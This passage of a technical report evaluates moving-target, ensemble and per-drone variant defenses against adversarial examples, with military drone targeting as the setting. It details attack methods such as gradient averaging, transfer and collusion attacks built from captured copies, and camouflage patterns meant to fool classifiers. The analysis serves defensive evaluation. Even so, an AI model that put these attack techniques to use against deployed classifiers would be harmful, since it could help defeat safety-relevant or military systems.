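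Poorly chosen odds can make a pool worse than a single model. Sengupta and colleagues adversarially trained the three networks that classify digits and added a stronger attack with many steps. With even odds, the most effective attack fooled the pool 23 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the convolutional network alone. The text of *MTDeep* gives 24 percent for the method itself, but this appears to be the figure for even odds. Based on the measured rates, the best odds, about 60 percent for the convolutional network and 40 percent for the perceptron, would reduce the worst case to 16 percent. These differences are uncertain because the researchers ran the stronger attack on just 20 digits, so a single digit changes a result by 5 percentage points.

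MTDeep's guarantee covers only the attacks the defender has listed. Every attack in its tables was built on a single network. Sengupta and colleagues did not try an attack built on the whole pool, which would be the equivalent of attack C.

### Tests on pictures and malware

An attacker who knows only some of the networks in the pool is much easier to resist. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, trained pools of 10, 20 and 50 networks with the same design and data but different random starting points. They gave the attacker the full parameters of one randomly chosen network, then drew again at random to pick the network that would answer. The attacker tried to make that network give a particular wrong answer. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures for a pool of ten. A single network was right on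 about 84 percent of unaltered pictures.

| Budget (on a scale from 0 to 1) | The network the attacker holds | Random choice from ten | Majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.5 | 82.5 | 87.6 |
| 0.03 | 43.5 | 71.7 | 84.8 |
| 0.08 | 15.8 | 58.1 | 66.5 |

Random choice helped a great deal, but the vote did better at every attack budget. The attacker had access to only one of the ten networks, so the other nine could outvote it, whereas a random draw sometimes picked it. On German traffic signs, at a budget of 0.06, accuracy was 47 percent for the attacked network, 65 percent for random choice and 75 percent for the vote. Pools of 20 or 50 networks did not do much better than pools of ten. A larger pool lowers the chance of drawing the attacked network, but that chance is already only 10 percent with ten networks, and the remaining errors depend on how well the attack transfers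 to the others.

The attack was also weak. An ordinary network kept 43.5 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.03, even though the attacker had all its parameters. In the DVERGE tests, ordinary ensembles scored zero at about the same budget against attackers who had only surrogates. Zhou and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the weights of one trained network each time it answered raised its accuracy under the same attack to 77.5 percent, higher than for a pool of ten separately trained networks. If such slight noise can disrupt an attack, the attack has barely pushed the picture into the wrong class. In a different series of tests, when Zhou and colleagues made the attack aim for a wrong answer with high confidence, the noisy network did no better than the original.

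Zhou and colleagues state that the method depends on keeping part of the pool secret. This condition is hard to meet on a drone, which has to carry the whole pool and may be captured.

Their most useful result may come from combining random choice with adversarial training. On the traffic signs, at a budget of 0.09, choosing at random among ten ordinary networks gave 51 percent accuracy, and choosing among ten adversarially trained ones gave 75 percent. A single adversarially trained network that the attacker held got only 26 percent right, about the same as an ordinary network.

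The most thorough comparisons of moving-target defenses come from malware detection, where a model classifies programs as harmful or harmless. The model receives a long list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the program has a certain feature, such as a call to a particular system function. An attacker adds or removes features until the model classifies the program as harmless. Only changes that should leave the program working are allowed, and this rule replaces the perturbation budget used for images.

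*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) designed a pool for this task. It trained many candidates from four families: neural networks, decision trees, random forests (large groups of decision trees) and support vector machines, which separate two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin. Many candidates were also adversarially trained. Each candidate's score added three measures of its success under attack and subtracted its rates of false alarms and missed malware. One version of the defense kept the five best candidates for each level of threat, and another kept the best from each family. The probability of drawing each model was set by a game like MTDeep's, set by the candidates' rank order, or made equal for all models. With rank order, three models would be drawn with probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

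When every input was an adversarial example from the strongest attacker, the best version of the random-choice defense classified 52.6 percent of Android programs from the DREBIN dataset correctly. An undefended neural network classified 7 percent correctly, and a majority vote of the same selected models at most 30 percent. Pools of models chosen for variety did better than pools of the five highest-scoring models, and choosing models with equal probability did worse than either method of calculating the probabilities. On Windows programs, where the attacker could only add features, the best versions classified every input correctly.

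Single models with heavy adversarial training also exceeded 50 percent on the Android programs, so the pool added little beyond the hardening of its members. The game's solution often used at most 30 percent of the selected models, and sometimes only one. Rashid and Such also set the odds of choosing each model using the same collections of adversarial examples on which they then tested the defense, so the odds were not tuned for new attacks. In a separate test with a new attack, the attacker only queried the defense and trained a surrogate on its answers, and succeeded up to 19 percent of the time on the Android programs.

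Rashid and Such, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, later attacked StratDef and three other moving-target defenses: MTDeep, which has five neural networks; Morphence, which has four models and renews them after 1,000 queries; and DeepMTD, which has 20 copies of one network with randomly altered weights. The attacker trained four surrogates, each from a different model family, on the defense's outputs and submitted an altered program only if it fooled at least three of them. The success rates in the next paragraph are transfer rates.

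This attack's highest success rate against any defense was 96 percent on each of two Android collections and 42 percent on the Windows programs. Averaged over all the defenses and attack strategies in the study, including weaker, older attacks, the success rates were 56 and 50 percent on the Android collections and 13 percent on the Windows programs. Most of the moving-target defenses did no better than a single adversarially trained network. StratDef resisted transfer attacks best, with an attack success rate below 1 percent on the larger Android collection, although its own inventors reported this result.

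Attackers who altered a program step by step, querying the defense after each change, usually did better than those who relied on transfer. Knowing only the defense's answers, they got past the defenses 72 percent of the time on DREBIN, 69 percent on the Windows programs and 90 percent on the larger Android collection, usually with fewer than 150 queries. StratDef limited their success rate on DREBIN to about 20 percent. The study found that attackers who also had the training data and knew which features were common in harmless programs could often defeat StratDef too.

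On malware, MTDeep failed because its calculation assigned all the probability to one network, so the defense never switched. The game's solution is a single model whenever that model resists the listed attacks better than any mixture would. The calculation was correct, but it left the other four networks unused. Rashid and Such checked for this by submitting the same program 100 times and noting whether the answer ever changed. They recommend that developers test whether a moving-target defense switches models once it is running. They also found no strong link between the number of models and the level of protection. DeepMTD, with 20 closely related networks, was among the weakest of the four defenses.

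Malware differs from pictures in ways that may affect these numbers. Changing a malware feature from zero to one is a large step, so an attacker needs fewer changes and queries. But the main findings don't depend on this. As with pictures, models from different families resisted transfer better than many copies of one design.

### Averaging over the random choice

*Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI* (Martin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), presented at a military communications conference, reports the one test aimed at military use. The defense was meant for systems that forces use in the field for face recognition, object detection and sorting documents, and it combined three kinds of randomness. Martin, Fan and colleagues trained a pool of models meant to be diverse, applied random affine transformations to each input (shifts, rotations and changes of scale or slant),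 and randomized the output decision. They then attacked the defense with iterative gradient-based methods.

The defense was ineffective against a white-box attacker, who could avoid the random outputs completely by building the attack on a deterministic surrogate, a version of the system without the random step. Martin and colleagues also found that their models were not diverse enough for such a defense to work. For a black-box attacker who used a group of models as a surrogate, they concluded that the defense's success depends crucially on attacks not transferring between the models. Attack C breaks this condition in the two-model game.

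A deterministic surrogate works because the attacker only needs a change to the picture that works for most draws, and does not have to predict which model will be drawn. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made this point about randomized defenses in general in 2018. They examined nine recently accepted defenses, found that seven relied on gradient masking, and defeated six of these completely and one partly. Some of the seven used randomness to mask their gradients. If a network changes at random each time, the gradient the attacker computes at one step may be wrong for the next, so an ordinary attack does not make steady progress.

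Their remedy was to average. At each step the attacker runs the randomized system k times, computes the gradient each time, and moves along the mean:

(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k) / k

The random parts tend to cancel, and what remains is the direction that raises the error on average over the draws. For a pool with known odds he does not even have to sample. If the drone draws model i with probability qᵢ, and that model's gradient is gᵢ, he follows

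q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + … + q_n g_n

If each model is equally likely to be chosen, this is the same as attacking a voting ensemble through its members' average error. Athalye and other colleagues first developed the technique, averaging over viewpoints to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles, including the turtle that a program classified as a rifle. One of the defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke this way dropped random parts of a network while it ran. Zhou and colleagues report that this defense's accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8 steps on the 255-step pixel scale.

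Averaging also defeats random changes to the input. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) tested three defenses that randomly alter a picture before classifying it. One crops and rescales the picture, one classifies many random points close to it, and their own adds random noise to every pixel and then reduces the picture's detail. All three helped against attackers who did not know about the defense or lacked the model's parameters. An attacker who knew everything defeated them all by combining averaging with a method for getting a usable gradient through steps that normally have none.

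The more randomness a defense used, the more steps or the larger changes this attacker needed. Sharad and colleagues suggest that a randomized defense may therefore be safe where the attacker must work in real time or can make only very small changes. An opponent who designs a paint pattern can work on it for months in advance. Averaging over a pool of ten models multiplies the computing he needs by about ten, which would not stop a state. The need for a larger change could matter more, because it may make the paint conspicuous to a human observer.

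### Whether a random choice can beat a fixed one

Theorists have disagreed about whether choosing a model at random can help against an attacker who knows the models and the probability of choosing each one. Much of the disagreement is about how often two models are vulnerable to different changes to the same picture.

Sort the pictures by what an attacker could do to two models within his budget. On a share a of pictures he can fool only model 1, and on a share b only model 2. On a share c he can fool either model, but no single change fools both. On a share d one change fools both at once. He succeeds against model 1 alone on a + c + d of pictures and against model 2 alone on b + c + d. If the drone draws the models with even odds, he succeeds on

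(a + b + c)/2 + d

Comparing the three expressions shows that the random draw beats both fixed models only if c is greater than the difference between a and b. Randomness gives real protection only on the pictures in c, because there the attacker has to choose one model to attack, and it gives none on the pictures in d.

Suppose a and b are each 10 percent, c is 50 percent and d is 10 percent. Each model alone fails on 70 percent of pictures, and the random draw fails on 45 percent. Now suppose model 1 is hardened and model 2 is not, so that a is zero, b is 40 percent, c is 10 percent and d is 40 percent. Model 1 alone fails on 50 percent, but the random draw fails on 65 percent because it sometimes picks the weaker model. This also explains why MTDeep's calculation sometimes assigned all the probability to one network.

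In *Randomization matters* (2020), Rafael Pinot and colleagues proved that for any fixed classifier, some randomized classifier performs better, under mild conditions on the data. In their proof, the best attack on a fixed model produces a predictable set of altered pictures, which a second model can learn to classify correctly. If the system uses the second model with a small probability, it gains more on the altered pictures than it loses elsewhere. The attacker is penalized for altering pictures, so he leaves alone those that the first model already gets wrong. Pinot and colleagues turned the proof into a training method and reported that the resulting mixtures of models did considerably better than adversarial training against strong attacks.

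*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that such gains came largely from weak tests. It proved that the usual test, the averaging attack, can miss adversarial examples. Suppose two models are equally likely to be chosen, and at some image their gradients are equal in length and opposite in direction. The average gradient is zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged and both models still classify it correctly. An attacker who followed only the first model's gradient might have fooled that model and so succeeded half the time.

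Their own attack goes through the models one at a time and keeps a change only if it raises the chance of a wrong answer. With it, they found that randomized ensembles were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained single models, across several network designs and datasets. The averaging attack had broken many other randomized defenses but was too weak to break this one. A developer who tests a pool with averaging alone may therefore overestimate its robustness. Diversity training makes this more likely, because it deliberately makes the models' gradients point in different directions.

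The theorem of Pinot and colleagues about what some mixture can do remains valid. But in 2023 Lucas Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues proved that for any randomized classifier with two possible answers, some fixed classifier does at least as well against an attacker with an ordinary perturbation budget. The fixed classifier need not be in the pool and may be a rule that combines the pool's members, as a vote does. So in a yes-or-no task such as "vehicle or no vehicle", choosing at random can improve on every model a developer has, but some fixed rule can always match that improvement. That rule may be hard to find, even though the theorem guarantees that it exists.

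Voting works better than random choice when attacks rarely transfer between models, while random choice limits the damage when they often do. Suppose a drone carries three models. If an attacker can fool any one of them but never two at once, the vote is always right and the random draw is wrong a third of the time. If the attacker can fool two at once, the vote is always wrong and the random draw is wrong two-thirds of the time. Zhou and colleagues' attacker was in the first case, but an attacker who has the whole pool of models is likely to be in the second.

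### Repeated attempts

A random draw gives an attacker who fails once another chance. If an input succeeds with probability p each time, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 5, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. With eleven tries, it exceeds 90 percent. If an attack can always fool at least one of five undefended models, each try against a randomly chosen model has at least a 20 percent chance of success, so 67 percent is the minimum for five tries.

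The formula assumes that each try is a new draw and that the 20 percent comes from the draw itself. If instead the attack works on one picture in five and fails on the rest whichever model is chosen, repeating it on a failed picture achieves nothing. Rashid and Such tested this by submitting each successful adversarial example 100 times. Against MTDeep, Morphence, DeepMTD and the voting defenses, the examples worked every time, as they would against a single fixed model. StratDef made repeated success less certain, but only slightly on DREBIN. When the attacker relied on transfer, the examples worked against it on average 95 times in 100 on DREBIN, 65 times on the larger Android collection and 53 times on the Windows programs.

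In combat, an attacker needs only one success when the system acts on a single answer and nobody can undo the result. A decoy needs to draw an expensive missile only once. If five painted trucks approach a bridge, each past its own drone, and one truck is enough to destroy the bridge, the opponent can accept losing the other four. A weapon that fires on a friendly vehicle after one wrong classification has also made a mistake that can't be undone. In these cases the defender should judge a pool by the chance of at least one failure over all the tries the opponent can make. A figure for a single try, such as "fooled 20 percent of the time", is misleading.

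An attacker hiding a truck from a drone's camera as it crosses open ground has to fool the model in frame after frame. If the drone draws a new model for each frame, and each draw has an independent 90 percent chance of being fooled, the truck stays hidden for a full second of 30 frames only about 4 percent of the time. The new draws help by making the errors in successive frames less alike, which RAND's calculation for video simply assumed.

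How much random choice helps depends on how the drone uses the models' answers. If it reacts to any frame in which a model recognizes a truck, one frame handled by a model that isn't fooled is enough to detect the truck, but a single mistake on a harmless vehicle also raises a false alarm. If it takes the majority over many frames to avoid such alarms, the result is about the same as a majority vote among the models. A pattern that fools two models out of three then almost always succeeds, since about two-thirds of the frames will be misclassified.

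How often the drone draws a model therefore matters as much as the odds. Suppose the pool has five equally likely models, and a pattern always fools one of them and never the others. If the drone draws again for each of five pictures, the chance of at least one error is 67 percent and the chance of five errors is 0.03 percent. If it draws once and keeps that model for all five pictures, both chances are 20 percent. Keeping one model for the whole encounter is better when the drone must not make a single mistake about a target, but changing it with every frame is better when the drone is searching for hidden vehicles.

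## Giving each platform its own variant, and attacks from several captured copies

A drone that takes a vote among its models or picks one at random has to carry every model in the pool, so an opponent who captures one drone may obtain them all. If each drone carries a single variant instead, the opponent gets only that variant, and an attack built on it has to transfer to work against the rest of the fleet. This protects the other drones only while attacks seldom transfer between variants and the opponent has captured few variants.

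### What a captured drone yields

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a Russian strike drone flying on the Sumy front. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that, according to the agency, the V2U can search for and select targets by itself using AI. Its computer, a Chinese Leetop A203, contains an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor module. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian news site, lists a solid-state drive among the parts and reports that the drone navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

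A drone that chooses its own targets must carry its model on board, most likely on that drive. But a list of parts and suppliers does not show whether the analysts recovered a working model, or whether its makers had encrypted it. There may also have been less to recover than the agency's description implies, since TechRadar notes that no other source has confirmed that the V2U is AI-enabled. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, wrote that drones with machine vision could memorize a target's image and lock on to it, but could not yet tell targets apart by themselves. Fooling a classifier does little to stop a drone that follows whatever its operator has marked.

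Drones on both sides of such a war may share hardware. Calibre Defence, a trade publication, names Helsing and Skydio among the Western companies that use Jetson computers. A method for extracting models from one maker's drone might therefore work on another's, unless the second maker protects the software better.

The strongest protection is hardware that computes with the parameters but never reveals them. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor such as Intel's SGX or ARM's TrustZone, or building it into a specialized chip. They assume that the protection works and did not test it. Even if the protection works, a captor may be able to train an imitation of the model on its answers. If it fails, he has white-box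 access, but only to one variant.

### Training variants that do not share weaknesses

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, assume that the protection fails and the attacker has all the parameters of one variant, but not the training data. They trained a set of "adversarially-disjoint" models, in which adversarial examples built on one model rarely work on the others. They did not try to make each model resist attacks built on itself, and such attacks succeed almost every time.

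Training minimizes a sum of four terms. The first is the models' ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the cosine between each pair of models' gradients, which also appears in the GAL penalty of Kariyappa and Qureshi. The other two penalize transfer directly. For two models i and j, training computes j's gradient gⱼ on a picture x with the right answer y, moves the picture along it, and measures the effect on model i:

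max( Lᵢ(x + ε₁gⱼ, y) − Lᵢ(x, y), 0 )

Here Lᵢ is model i's error and ε₁ sets the size of the step. If an attack built on model j raises model i's error from 0.1 to 2.1, the penalty is 2. If the attack lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, the penalty is zero. The sum covers every pair of models in both directions. The fourth term is the same except that it replaces gⱼ with tanh(gⱼ), which smoothly squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1 to imitate attacks that move every pixel by the same amount.

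To find out which terms matter, Abdelnabi and Fritz trained sets of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with some terms left out. They then altered images to fool one network, using a seven-step attack limited to changes of about 8 brightness steps out of 255, and tested the altered images on the other two.

| Penalties used in training | Accuracy on attacks built on another model |
|---|---|
| Gradient cosine only | 21% |
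| Transfer terms only | 85.9% |
| Both | 96.2% |

Separating the gradients was not enough. With the cosine penalty alone, accuracy was 30 to 40 percent after a few passes through the data and then fell, even though the gradients kept moving apart. Abdelnabi and Fritz explain that a network's error is curved, so two perpendicular directions can both raise it. The cosine penalty still helped early in training, and the best results came from using all the terms for about eight passes and then dropping the cosine penalty.

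The method worked for sets of up to eight models. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell slightly, from 94.1 percent for a single ordinary network to 93.5 percent. The table shows how often, in percent, models in the set were right on pictures altered to fool another member. For comparison, it includes three adversarially trained networks, which scored 85 percent on unaltered pictures.

| Attack | Three adversarially trained | Three disjoint | Five disjoint | Eight disjoint |
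|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 59.0 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| 20 steps with momentum | 34.4 | 96.2 | 91.8 | 83.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 8.3 | 89.5 | 79.7 | 79.1 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a model misclassify it. Its high-confidence version requires the model to be wrong by a wide margin, which helps the attack transfer. The attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, and fooling an adversarially trained network takes a larger change, so the 8.3 percent figure probably makes those networks look weaker than they are.

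Attacks transferred more often as the set of models grew, and much more often between some pairs than others. For eight models under the high-confidence attack, the standard deviation of the transfer rate across pairs was almost 19 percentage points. A fleet manager who looks only at the average could deploy two variants that share most of their weaknesses.

The tests also leave out an obvious opponent, one who trains his own surrogate on his own pictures of the army's vehicles. Every attack came from a model inside the set, which is the kind of attack the training penalized. The penalty never covered an outside surrogate. GAL and DVERGE ensembles both lost accuracy when attackers chose better surrogates. The attacks tested are also old, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes newer ones that transfer far better.

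### How quickly an opponent collects the variants

Suppose the army spreads n variants equally across its fleet. The opponent holds m of them and builds a pattern that fools all m every time. If the remaining variants are right on a share A of the patterned pictures, the accuracy of the fleet as a whole is

(n − m)/n × A

With one of three variants captured, the formula gives ⅔ × 95.8, or 63.9 percent, under the 20-step attack. Abdelnabi and Fritz measured 63.9 percent, averaged over all combinations of attacked and answering model. For eight variants the formula gives ⅞ × 89.9, or 78.7 percent, and they measured the same. The agreement confirms that the captured variant failed practically every time, but it isn't independent evidence, because A comes from the same experiment.

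The first factor caps fleet accuracy at 67 percent with three variants and 88 percent with eight, whatever the training method. Each added variant raises the cap by less than the one before, and A tends to fall as n grows. Under the 20-step attack, going from seven variants to eight added only 0.6 percentage points to fleet accuracy. Under the momentum attack, fleet accuracy was between 73 and 74 percent with six, seven or eight variants.

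Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested an attacker who holds several variants, averages their outputs and attacks the result as if it were one model. In a set of four, an attacker with two variants fooled both of them every time, while the other two were still right on 91 to 97 percent of the pictures. When the attacker had three, the last one was still right on 97 to 98 percent. With all four captured, each variant's accuracy was at most 0.1 percent. By the formula, fleet accuracy falls from about 70 percent with one variant captured to 47 percent with two, 24 percent with three and about zero with all four.

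Holding more variants therefore did not help the attacker against those he lacked, but in the experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues, each doubling of the number of surrogates made attacks transfer better. The disjoint training may explain the difference, because it made each model resistant to changes that work on the others. The attack may also have been weak, since simple averaging does not align the surrogates' gradients as the methods of Liu, Chen and colleagues do.

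A larger perturbation budget also weakens the protection. With 100 steps and a budget of about 30 out of 255, fleet accuracy was 46 percent for five variants and 43 percent for seven. Dividing by the first factor of the formula puts A at roughly 57 and 50 percent, compared with more than 90 percent at the smaller budget. The theory of overlapping adversarial subspaces predicts this drop. Larger budgets matter for physical attacks because someone painting a truck can change its colors by more than 8 brightness steps.

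An opponent usually can't choose which drones he shoots down, and some of his captures will be duplicates. In a large fleet, the chance that k random captures all miss a given variant is (1 − 1/n)ᵏ, so he obtains on average

n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ)

different variants. The table applies this to eight variants, with A at 90 percent throughout.

| Drones captured | Different variants obtained, on average | Share of the fleet with other variants | Fleet accuracy under attack |
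|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 88% | 79% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 26% | 24% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 7% | 6% |

The attacker needs about 22 captures on average to collect every variant. Strike drones fly toward the enemy, so an army could quickly lose that many intact or nearly intact drones to jamming, crashes or warheads that fail to explode.

The adversarially trained networks degrade much less. A fleet with three of them scored 54.5 percent under the 20-step attack, and the averages imply that each kept about 45 percent even when the attacker had its parameters. On these numbers, eight disjoint variants do better than hardened ones until the attacker holds about three of the eight, and worse once the attacker holds more than four. Abdelnabi and Fritz leave open whether developers can combine the two methods, or whether hardening a model and separating it from others fundamentally conflict.

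The protection also depends on how evenly the variants are spread across the fleet. If one variant flies on half the drones and seven others split the rest evenly, a randomly captured drone will carry the common variant half the time. On average, the captured variant will be on 29 percent of the fleet (the sum of the squared shares), compared with 12.5 percent if all eight variants had equal shares. An army that introduces new variants gradually will have unequal shares for a while.

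The surest defense against repeated capture is to give every drone its own variant. If an opponent captures ten of 200 drones, the other 95 percent carry variants he has never held, and his attacks on them work only if they transfer. Joint training cannot supply 200 variants, because it has to separate every pair of models, and the number of pairs rises from 28 for eight models to 19,900 for 200. Even with five models, Abdelnabi and Fritz found that applying every pairwise penalty at each step lowered accuracy on both attacked and ordinary pictures. They recovered most of the loss by penalizing only three randomly chosen models at a time. Adding a fifth model to four finished ones also gave worse results, so an army could not simply train another variant whenever it lost one.

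### Rewriting one trained model into many copies

Zhang, Xu and colleagues start from one trained model and alter it slightly for each recipient, with no further training. They assume that a seller gives each buyer a different copy, and that a malicious buyer searches his own copy for an attack to use on someone else's, for example by defacing a road sign that a competitor's self-driving car will pass. He can query his copy about a million times but cannot read its parameters, and he can try only one or a few pictures on the victim's copy.

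For any input x, a rewritten copy adds two sets of class scores and rescales the total:

original model's scores for x + scores from a component with a secret seed

Each copy has a different seed. An attack on one copy targets the sum, so if the secret component produces most of the change in the scores, the attack will not work on other copies.

The simpler of the two kinds of component shuffles the original model's scores among the classes, multiplies them by a weight below 1 (0.8 on CIFAR-10), and adds them to the original scores. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a truck until the original model gives "truck" 80 percent and "ship" 20 percent. In a copy that adds 0.8 times the truck score to "ship", "ship" gets 20 + 64 = 84 points and "truck" gets 80, so the copy misclassifies the picture. In another copy, the extra truck points go to "horse" instead. The scores are then 80 for "truck",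 64 for "horse" and 20 for "ship", so that copy is right. The number of different copies is limited to the number of ways to order the classes. Ten classes allow 3.6 million copies, but a model with only three classes, such as tanks, trucks and cars, allows six unless the developer adds dummy classes.

The other kind of component, called an attractor, borrows from digital watermarking, which hides marks in pictures. In the better of two versions, the seed generates a set of random pixel patterns for each class. The component multiplies the picture by each pattern, adds up the products, and gives the class more points the closer the total is to one of a series of evenly spaced values. A small change to the picture can move a total toward or away from one of these values, so the scores rise and fall steeply over short distances. An attack that follows the steepest slope is drawn toward these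 bumps in the scores and away from the weaknesses of the original model. The bumps are in different places in each copy, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the gradients of two copies made this way were almost perpendicular.

They tested the copies with the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, which use only a model's final answer. The table gives transfer rates between copies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

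| How the copies differ | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 |
| Shuffled scores | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 |
| Attractors, simpler version | 40.1 | 47.7 | 39.1 |
| Attractors, better version | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Better attractors and separate training | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

Only the better attractors did consistently better than training each copy separately. On German traffic signs, they cut the transfer rate of the first two attacks to below 1 percent, but GeoDA's rate was 8.4 percent, slightly higher than the 7.8 percent between separately trained copies. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 96.3 to 94.5 percent. Making another copy takes almost no computation.

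The rates for separate training look surprisingly low, since Mahmood and colleagues had found rates of 86 to 100 percent between separately trained copies on CIFAR-10 using different kinds of attacks. The attacks in the table, HopSkipJump and its relatives, search for the smallest change that makes one copy wrong. The result lies barely past that copy's decision boundary, so a copy with a slightly different boundary can still get the right answer. An attacker who wanted the change to work on other copies would push it further. The low rates are therefore partly due to using attacks that were not designed to transfer, and they do not show how attractors would perform against better attacks.

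Rewriting has a deeper weakness if the hardware protection fails. An opponent who extracts the software from one drone can separate the original model from the component with the secret seed, then build an attack on the original model, which all 200 drones share. Zhang, Xu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker never sees the parameters. Training several originals and rewriting each of them would limit the damage to the drones that share an original, apart from attacks that transfer between originals.

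### Collusion attacks on rewritten copies

No collusion attack on rewritten copies existed, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues designed one. Several malicious buyers pool their copies, as an opponent would pool captured drones. The researchers assumed that the buyers had reconstructed the parameters of their copies. The attack averages the outputs of all the copies and uses DeepFool, which repeatedly steps toward the nearest decision boundary, to find a change that fools the average. It then keeps only the altered pictures that also fool each copy separately.

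Averaging across copies tends to cancel the bumps, because each copy has them in different places, but it preserves the weaknesses that the original models share. The success rate against a copy outside the group rose roughly linearly as the attackers pooled more copies, though it stayed below the rate for separately trained copies without attractors. If the rise continues, enough copies will defeat the defense completely.

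*Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) examined which part of a copy the successful attacks affected. On each picture, nearly all the change in the correct class's score usually came from just one part, either the attractors or the original model. In most attacks it came from the attractors, but their share shrank when the attackers pooled eight copies.

Their remedy is to vary the attractors' weight from picture to picture, according to the gap between the original model's two highest scores. When the gap is large, the model is confident, so the weight can be high without changing the answer. The weight is also high when the gap is small, because the picture is close to the boundary and an attack could easily cross it, but there it is raised only until it starts to reduce accuracy slightly. Between these extremes the weight is nearly zero. As the attacker alters the picture,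 the gap changes, and so does the surface he is searching. Zhang, Fang and Chang expect this to make many attacks get stuck in loops.

Under the DeepFool collusion attack, the success rate on CIFAR-10 leveled off at about 15 percent, even when the attackers pooled 40 copies, whereas it had kept rising with fixed-weight attractors. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was slightly higher than before, at 95.1 percent. If the 15 percent rate held for a fleet of 200 drones, each with a unique copy, and an opponent captured 40 of them, a pattern that fooled all 40 would fool about 24 of the remaining 160.

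In a second collusion attack, Zhang, Fang and Chang changed the boundary attack so that the picture had to fool every pooled copy at every step. The attack could not handle many copies, so they tested at most ten on CIFAR-10 and eight on traffic signs. As they added copies, success grew much more slowly than with fixed attractors, but they could not tell whether it was leveling off or still rising.

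The true limit may not be 15 percent. With adaptive attractors, attackers often failed even against their own copy. HopSkipJump succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 97.5 percent for fixed attractors, and GeoDA 26 percent, compared with 95. Part of the drop may come from a limit on the size of the change. *Adaptive Attractors* imposes one in its tests, but its figures for fixed attractors are identical to those of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who mention no such limit. The rest of the drop suggests gradient masking, because the attractors mislead the search without removing the original model's weaknesses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already defeated several defenses of that kind. A related defense planted "trapdoor" patterns in a single model to catch attackers, and Abdelnabi and Fritz note that later attacks partly got around it by avoiding the traps.

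Zhang, Fang and Chang's own simulation supports this. One version, in which the attacker drew possible changes at random instead of searching for them, predicted much higher success with a few copies than the real attack achieved. The researchers suggest that real attacks find only a small part of the adversarial examples that exist. A better search might find more of them.

The inventors of these schemes ran all the tests described here. The collusion attacks in both papers treat each copy as a single unit, even though the DeepFool version assumes the attackers have recovered each copy's parameters. An adaptive attack would take a copy apart and target the original model inside it. Until an independent group tries this, the 15 percent figure is best read as the result of one particular attack.

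### Tracing an attack to the copy it came from

If drones carry different variants of a model, a pattern built to fool one variant may contain traces of it. An army that recovers a truck painted with the pattern could then work out which variant the opponent has been studying and change the model on the drones that use it.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, built copies for this purpose. Each has the same classifier C and its own small network T, called a tracer, and adds their outputs:

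Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α Tᵢ(x)

The tracer is trained so that slight noise in the picture changes its output a great deal. An attack on a copy therefore mostly affects its tracer, because that is the easiest part to change. To find the source, an investigator feeds the altered picture to every tracer and subtracts each tracer's score for the right class from its score for the wrong one. The tracer with the largest difference identifies the copy the attack came from. All the tracers are the same trained network, with the outputs in a different order for each copy. Any two orders may agree in at most one position, which allows 90 copies when there are ten classes.

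Fang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with five copies of a ResNet-18. With the tracer's weight, α, at 0.15, they traced 96 to 98 percent of the examples from four attacks that used only the model's answers. With ten copies, the rate stayed above 96 percent. Tracing matters most when an attack also fools other copies. A higher α made such transfer less likely and, in this test, made the examples that did transfer harder to trace. At an α of 0.05, 686 of 1,000 HopSkipJump examples transferred, and the method traced 93 percent of them. At 0.15, only 108 transferred, and the method traced 75 percent of them.

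Tracing accuracy also fell from 98 to 50 percent when an attacker built adversarial examples on two copies at once. A change that fools both copies relies more on the classifier they share, so it shows less of either tracer's influence. Fang and colleagues restored accuracy to 97.5 percent by training a separate classifier for each copy and pushing the classifiers' gradients apart. But this gives up the main advantage of rewriting, which is that one trained model serves every copy.

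In Cheng, Min and colleagues' *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (2023), each copy carries a watermark made from a random mask, and the investigator needs only the altered picture, not the original. Both methods start from a digital adversarial example. In a photograph of a painted truck, shadow, distance or viewing angle could hide a mark that depends on small differences between pixels.

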